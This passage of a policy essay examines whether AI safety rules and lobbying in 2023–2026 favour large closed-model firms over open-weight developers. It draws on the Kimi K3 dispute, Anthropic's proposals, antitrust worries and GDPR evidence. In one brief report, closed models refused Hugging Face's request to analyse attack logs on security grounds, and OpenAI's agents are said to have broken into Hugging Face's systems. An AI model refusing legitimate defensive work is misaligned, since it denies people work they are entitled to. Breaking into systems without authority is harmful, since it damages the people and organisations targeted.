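| OpenAI | Federal licensing agency, 2023 | Sought it, with lighter rules for small and open developers | Little below the threshold; might have prevented open releases above it |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and their data centres, 2023 | Sought it | Similar, with added limits on who could host the models |
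| Google | Single federal AI regulator, 2023 | Opposed it | None, since existing agencies would have kept the work |
| OpenAI | High-risk status for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2022 | Opposed it | Helped open developers by reducing their duties too |
| Mistral | Binding EU rules for foundation models, 2023 | Opposed them | Would have reduced duties for open and closed developers |
| OpenAI and Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Defeat spared future open frontier models an uncertain liability |
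| Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | The same |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Sought a weaker version, then gave it cautious support | Small for most developers; a serious legal risk for the largest open models |
| OpenAI | Restrictions on Chinese models, 2025 | Sought them | Would have cut off some of the best open models |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Supported it | Small: disclosure duties for the largest developers, with no bar on publishing weights |
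| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Did not endorse it; asked for credit for complying with other schemes | Little |
| OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Federal rules to override state AI laws, 2025 | Sought them | Would remove state duties for open and closed developers alike |
| Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president | Leading the Future, 2025 | Funded it | Favours candidates opposed to state rules on either kind of model |

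## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models and slowing development

In July 2026, the companies LeCun had accused in 2023 faced an open model almost as good as their own, and the White House was considering restricting it. If the companies wanted the government to shut out open rivals, this was an unusually good time to ask. Their actions that summer and autumn are a stricter test of the lobbying claim than their earlier record, because open competitors had been further behind until then.

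### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. It was the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a platform for comparing AI models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it also beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Three days after the unveiling, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and a company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by letting others run its model.

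On 21 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government was examining whether Chinese developers had built their models with intellectual property taken from American companies. He threatened sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Kratsios claimed Moonshot had built a platform for switching rapidly between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, although the US government restricts Chinese access to the most advanced AI hardware.

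The claim about Fable is doubtful. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said K3 was already in internal testing by April or May, and who was waiting for the government to publish its evidence. Fable reached the public only in June and was then offline for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot had little time to copy it. Moonshot could still have copied other models. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, a claim that also comes from a company with a financial interest. Moonshot had not publicly answered Kratsios when Hamit and NDTV reported the accusation.

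Within days, the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Just Security lists other measures that officials floated, including declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial dealings involving the models, banning them from government systems, requiring disclosures, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators issue warning letters.

Dean Ball had already described how such warnings might work. He had advised the White House on technology in 2025, and *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reported that he joined OpenAI in June to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. After K3 appeared, he predicted in a post on X, summarised by The Decoder, that the administration would discourage companies from using Chinese open models by making it legally risky. He saw no need to ban open source, and called the idea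 of a ban "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion". He thought agencies could issue informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve warning about possible backdoors in Chinese models, and regulated companies would stay away even if the reasons were not very good. He expected the government to avoid frightening the big cloud companies, because start-ups would otherwise move to less reputable hosts.

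Ball worded this as a guess about what officials would come to see as their best strategy. He didn't ask them to adopt it, though he evidently thought it would work. It still looked damning to anyone who believed LeCun's accusation, because an OpenAI executive was explaining how to drive free competitors out of much of the market without a ban. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, but points out that many of the people guiding the discussion have an incentive to play down how good those models are.

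Ball was less guarded about the long run, writing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", "a dystopian hellscape". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that customers who switch to a cheaper model have decided that the best one isn't worth the price, which is ordinary competition. It also argued that Ball contradicted himself by holding both that the most advanced models are very valuable and that open weights would destroy the investment needed to build them. The two claims can be consistent, because a model may be worth a great deal to its users while its developer recovers little of the cost if a free near-copy appears within months. But that argument is about how to pay for research and does not depend on open models being dangerous.

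David Sacks, who still advised the administration, called K3's performance concerning but complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He publicly championed open-weight models while his colleagues were threatening the best-known Chinese developer of such models.

### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Jensen Huang published on 24 July, was the industry's response to talk of restrictions. The signatories began with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs much of the internet and many military systems. They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They said customers can also keep control of their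 data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They argued that open weights create competition too, and expected the benefits to reach chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model once they release it and modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, reasoning that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength. They added that outsiders cannot see how closed models fail, and that relying on a handful of them would create single points of failure for society. An incident that month supported the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight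 AI*, the models blocked the request on security grounds, and the company used open models on its own machines instead.

The letter is narrower than its reception suggested and does not mention China or Kimi K3. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern to address through targeted legal action. A company could therefore sign the letter and still want sanctions against Moonshot.

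Several of the 25 original signatories had been in the dispute from the start, including Mozilla, Meta, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 2 August the list had grown to 235 companies, including Amazon, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic was the only leading closed-model company that did not sign.

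This fits poorly with Ng's account of the industry. He had said in 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, yet when Washington was considering restrictions, two of the three largest sellers of closed models publicly opposed them. Signing takes little effort, though, and OpenAI's support for open models that month was qualified. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. OpenAI also warned against distillation. Its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. The company had not said how such a framework would treat open weights.

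OpenAI had its own reasons to dislike a ban. In June the White House had asked it to limit the release of its next model to users approved by the government, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that the company was worried about officials deciding which models developers may offer. She interviewed its president, Greg Brockman, the day before the letter appeared. He told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not say outright that he opposed a ban. In March 2025 OpenAI had urged governments to prohibit Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. By July 2026 it had either changed its mind or decided that a government with the power to ban a competitor's model could also restrict OpenAI's models.

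### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic's absence led Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its sales. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

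His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or for repression at home. He thought it would not matter whether that government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one China trained in secret for its army. His second worry was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would not behave as intended. He thought open weights could be riskier in this respect, because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them.

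Amodei then proposed three measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Each could leave users with fewer or weaker open models, though none would ban them.

The chip controls would slow open-weight models indirectly. They apply equally to Chinese companies that keep their models closed. But Chinese developers dominate the open-weight category, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out, so slowing them would slow the supply of the best free models. Amodei counted this as a benefit, writing that the controls would also hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Anthropic would gain commercially from the delay, whether or not it wanted to.

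Action against distillation would affect open models more directly. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and that many of the companies doing it publish their weights. If he is right, stopping it would put open-weight models further behind. The effect on honest open developers would depend on how the government identified offenders. Cancelling fraudulent accounts would barely affect them, but sanctions on finished models could, because it is hard to prove from the outside where a model learned its skills, and businesses might avoid any model under suspicion. Axios reported that advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft would restrict independently built models. Some critics also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to defend intellectual property, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright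 lawsuit over pirated books.

Even a neutral-sounding testing mandate could become a ban on publishing the most capable models. Suppose a test shows that a model can give serious help with a biological weapon unless its safeguards are working. A closed developer can pass by adding filters and checking customers' identities, but an open developer has only safeguards that users can remove. The regulator would then have to either judge the open model without its safeguards and fail it, or ignore that users can remove them, which would make the test of little use. Amodei wanted testing to settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether anyone can reduce it. He mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer.

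Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. If China refused, the United States could either let people use untested Chinese models or keep those models off American servers. The second option would be close to the ban he had rejected.

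He agreed with much of Huang's letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he objected to its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology broad access would help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He thought only the tests he wanted could settle such questions.

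The timing of his proposals slightly weakens the charge against him. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory testing on 10 June, five weeks before K3 appeared, so he did not devise it in response to K3. He had supported chip controls for longer. But Anthropic was already selling closed models when it began asking for both, and the dates don't show why it wanted them.

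In August, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast. After Amodei defended himself on X, Sacks wrote that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. He thought long queues for testing would handicap the United States against China. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. Sacks said that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize". LeCun had voiced the same fear of concentrated control in 2023.

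Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. In a passage of his post preserved by The Code, he cited the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and tests at a federal standards centre that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also argued that slowing only the very best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers, including open-weights". This is a fair point about a company that is some way behind, but a challenger that caught up would face the same limits, and an open developer would then find them harder to meet.

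### A proposal to slow down together

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

On 12 September Amodei turned the idea into a three-step proposal. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow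 waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Two members of the administration rejected the idea for opposite reasons. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The next day Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were asking for barriers to entry. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Ferguson was making the exclusion claim, whereas Trump's objection makes sense only if the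 rules would hurt the companies asking for them.

The companies disagreed about the waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three leading developers had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need one. Former officials backed him. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 government policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical details of cyber threats, but does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, so he had more reason than OpenAI to ask for protection.

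Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from them. The last category may well include distillation. None of these categories would let companies agree to slow down. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, so the effort began before Amodei's September essay.

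Even so, sharing information can disadvantage those left out. If the three largest closed developers share information about threats and agree on what counts as a safe release, a university or open-weight start-up may later have to meet a standard it did not help write. PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies worried a waiver would strengthen the industry's biggest firms.

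On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs dated most of the coordination to 12 September but traced its beginnings to the employees' letter in July. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) notes that they also did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

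The public evidence for an agreement is thin, since four executives endorsed a general idea without naming a speed, a date or a penalty for not complying. The private talks that Lehane described might interest a court more, although he said they concerned safety. The plaintiffs complained of harm to customers and did not claim that the companies had tried to shut out open models.

An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would help open rivals unless something else held those rivals back. Companies can profit from restricting their output only if outsiders don't fill the gap, and Moonshot, which was outside the agreement, had just shown how close it was to them. The critics' case is stronger when the proposals are taken together, because chip controls and action against distillation would let the leading American companies slow down without being overtaken. Amodei defends the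 combination on those grounds, because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build the most powerful AI first. The proposals would serve both Anthropic's safety aims and its commercial position, so it is impossible to tell from the proposals alone which mattered more to the company.

### The bills and Anthropic's leaked draft

The most developed bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require audits and risk assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the independent assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lehane said OpenAI supported both the bill and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that was still being developed,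 or "whatever we can get through".

At the state level, OpenAI preferred milder rules than Anthropic did. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that included independent tests every six months, public reports on the results and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements.

Some defenders of open models objected that even if the FRONTIER Act spared those models at first, a regulator could later change the Act's thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, answered that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any model, whatever the government learns about it. He is right that the two aims conflict when a model is dangerous. But the objectors could accept that and still want Congress, rather than an appointed official, to decide when to extend the rules.

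The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down, possibly by cutting off users' access. If that duty covered copies on other people's computers, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of an advanced model. The first draft of SB 1047 raised the same problem.

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing its own bill to a few congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if there were an imminent and foreseeable disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously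 injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework on which Anthropic based its draft would cover only developers that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. That would exempt nearly every start-up and university, whether or not it publishes weights. A large company such as Meta would probably be covered either way. For an open developer, the power to block a model would matter most before release, because a judge could still stop a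 closed service later but could not recall published weights.

The critics who read Anthropic's leaked draft bill mostly thought it too weak, which would be odd if Anthropic had meant it to shut out competitors. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who had earlier listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, thought courts would find it harder to stop a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He also pointed out that it had no licensing for auditors, who might compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

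The draft bill looks more like protection from the government than from open-weight competitors. In June, officials had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. The bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to seek such a suspension and required a judge to order it. Bullock saw a legitimate reason for these limits, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad emergency power. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and critics did not think this bill was strong enough.

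Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz reproduces his answer in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to narrow the section on state laws. He also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency. He noted that the bill would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as the model's release.

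At the end of November Amodei outlined a stricter law, with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI development. He also asked Congress for three bills on chip controls. He now wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could add to, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points but doubted that tests and audits would have much effect unless someone worked out how to enforce them. Preserving existing liability would leave the largest open developers with the same uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care that had troubled Meta under SB 1047.

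### What the government actually did

By mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections. On 30 November Amodei was still describing what such a law might contain. The administration relied on executive orders and voluntary commitments. In June Trump signed an order that set up nominally voluntary government reviews of new models before release. In September the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. The ban on Chinese open models and the emergency powers that officials suggested in July appear to have remained proposals.

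The restrictions that did take effect fell on closed American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department banned foreigners, both inside the United States and abroad, from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for all its customers to comply. According to Page, the order reportedly followed a warning to the White House from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, whose staff had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI was asked to limit its next release to approved users. Both measures were possible because the companies controlled access to their models, and no official could have given the same order about weights that people had already downloaded.

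## Whether safety rules favour large firms

The federal measures of 2026 were orders and requests to particular companies. Ng and Gurley had feared something more lasting, a law that every developer would have to follow to stay in business. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws on powerful AI models, so the exclusion claim can be checked against actual rules.

Even some investors in the accused companies support the claim. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, said in September 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and risked an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. An oligopoly would raise the value of his Anthropic shares, although his investment firm also backs many other technology companies. He was objecting mainly to the companies' influence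 over policy, whereas the economic argument concerns what the rules cost.

### A cost that does not grow with sales

Much of the work of complying with a rule, such as reading the law, writing a safety plan and hiring an auditor, costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If, hypothetically, every AI developer had to buy a $2 million audit each year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audit. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%, which may be more than its profit.

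The large company could even gain from the audit. If the audit drove a few start-ups out of business and the large company made another $20 million a year from their customers, it would probably earn back the fee. A firm might therefore support a rule that costs it money.

Legislators can reduce the effect by exempting small firms. The table uses the same invented audit and exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

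| Yearly revenue (invented) | Audit as a share of revenue, no exemption | Audit as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption does not make the rule neutral, because the $600 million firm still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion firm. But no firm pays more than 0.4% of its revenue, which is the share for a firm with exactly $500 million, and a cost of that size rarely decides whether a company survives.

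It also makes sense to compare the cost of the audit with the cost of training, not just with revenue. For a developer that has spent $100 million on training a model, the audit adds 2%. At the frontier, computing costs have already kept out nearly everyone the audit might have deterred.

### What the GDPR did to websites and apps

The best evidence on technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

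Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. Most sites rely on outside vendors to sell advertisements, host videos or count visitors, and a visitor's browser contacts those vendors directly, so the researchers could record which vendors each site used. They browsed through a connection that appeared to be in France, so the sites treated them as people the law protects.

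One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate, rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the rise. By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but not in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Concentration among advertising vendors had risen by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

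Fixed costs may not be the main explanation. The websites chose their vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they favoured large ones for better products or more reliable compliance, which would lower the websites' own legal risk. Exempting small vendors would not remove the second motive, because website owners who fear a fine will still prefer a supplier with a large legal department. The same could easily happen in AI, where a bank may prefer a well-known closed service to free weights from an unfamiliar laboratory, even if the law places no requirements on the laboratory. Dean Ball's prediction that official warnings would scare companies away from Chinese models relied on this kind of caution.

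It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The websites may have gone back to small vendors because the law turned out to be manageable, or because nobody was enforcing it. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites had also been using more vendors for over a decade, and the researchers had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. They did not observe prices either, so they could not tell whether the more concentrated market raised prices for websites.

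*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects in mobile apps. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019, and found that more than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect and that the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

The researchers' explanation is that developers cannot know in advance how well an app will do, so they launch it if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make. The GDPR raised that cost and, by limiting the use of personal data in advertising, lowered the expected revenue, so developers dropped their less promising ideas. But some ideas that look unpromising turn out to be hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.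 The researchers estimated that in the long run users would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had deleted many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google had announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then carried out the first large clear-out in its app store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, also subject to the GDPR, had about as many apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first. It lost roughly a tenth of them over the following quarters, but it had already been shrinking at a similar pace.

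Janßen and colleagues concluded that changes in Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits. The comparison with Apple makes this conclusion hard to accept, and the figure of one third is probably much too high. Deletions explain the fall in new apps less easily, though the Oxford researchers think stricter reviews and a new search system contributed to it.

The app study's survey of 650 German developers is stronger evidence because it asked them directly. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures exclude developers who had quit altogether. The survey shows that compliance discourages developers from offering products, but neither it nor the count of apps shows that large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

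The app study is a poor guide to the effects of laws on frontier AI. App makers are numerous and often tiny, and the GDPR raised their costs and reduced their main source of income. The American AI laws mostly require a few very large developers to publish documents. The study would be a better guide to a rule that covered everyone who adapts or deploys a model. The finding that websites preferred large suppliers applies better to frontier AI laws, because that preference depends only on customers fearing legal trouble.

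### Cigarettes, factories and restaurants

Rules in other industries have had mixed effects on competition. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that advertising restrictions increased concentration in the cigarette and alcohol markets. A likely reason is that newcomers need advertising more than well-known brands do. Requiring AI models to stay closed might have a similar effect, since publishing weights is one of the cheapest ways for an unknown laboratory to win users.

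Workplace safety gives a more reassuring example. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian firms randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The inspected firms' sales, employment and credit ratings did not suffer, and they were no more likely to close.

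A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The study measured the effect of enforcing rules that already applied to both groups, so it cannot show what the rules cost. It also did not measure market shares. Still, the fixed-cost argument predicts harm to single-site firms in particular, and the researchers could not detect any in roughly a decade of data.

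Kahn compares AI safety rules to the food safety and employment rules that San Francisco's restaurants must follow. He accepts that chains can comply more easily, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that heavy regulation and lively competition can coexist where opening a business is fairly cheap. Training a frontier model is expensive, so that market would have few competitors with or without safety rules, and losing one would matter more.

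### What the AI laws require and of whom

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the laws apply to any developer, including a foreign one, whose models people in those states can use.

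A developer with less revenue still has some duties if its model exceeds the computing threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Californian law, lists them. The developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents it discovers, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and protect employees who raise concerns. None of these duties requires an outside auditor, and the attorney general can seek the law's fines only from large developers.

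Large developers must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. California's legislators noted that the leading companies already published such plans voluntarily. The law therefore places little extra burden on those companies, while a newcomer that passes the revenue threshold may have to write its first plan.

The European AI Act has no revenue threshold. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. The exemption depends on the licence, so a model whose licence stops some people from using it freely, as Llama's does, probably does not qualify. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk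 if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Such a model loses the exemption and its developer faces further duties, though the developer may try to persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

The difference between the European threshold of 10^25 calculations and the American one of 10^26 matters a good deal for open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European threshold to train but fell well short of the American one. It would have the full set of duties in Europe and none under the three state laws.

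| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Costs written into the law | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 calculations, whatever the revenue | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, reducing risks, incident reports and security | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt from documentation below the threshold; no exemption above it |
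| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, risk summaries, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Same as closed models |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at the state's universities | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers | A share of the regulator's expenses; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as closed models |
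| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The auditor's fee and a share of the regulator's expenses; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as closed models |

Illinois comes closest to the invented example because it alone requires an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not set a price for the audit, and the first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody knows what they will cost. For a firm just above the threshold, an audit would have to cost $5 million to reach 1% of revenue.

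A shortage of auditors could raise the price of audits and let the richest developers outbid the rest. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed a similar audit requirement until 2030 so that an AI auditing industry could grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois allows less time, and it requires that the auditor have access to experts in frontier safety and that neither party have a financial interest in the other. Many of those experts have worked for the leading companies and may still own shares in them.

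Illinois and New York will also charge each large developer a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the scheme. Illinois legislators did not define what the shares should be proportional to. Shares based on revenue would burden all covered firms alike, while equal shares would burden the smallest most.

Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, published a governance framework to match the three states' rules. OpenAI can afford an auditor, but so can Google, Meta and its other main competitors. The start-ups the critics worry about do not have to hire one.

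### Whether the exemptions protect open developers

Critics can reply that a later legislature could narrow or remove an exemption. California's legislators gave them some reason to worry by writing into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It cannot change the definitions itself, and the law requires it to keep the second one for "well-resourced" developers. In Europe the Commission can change the computing threshold itself, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

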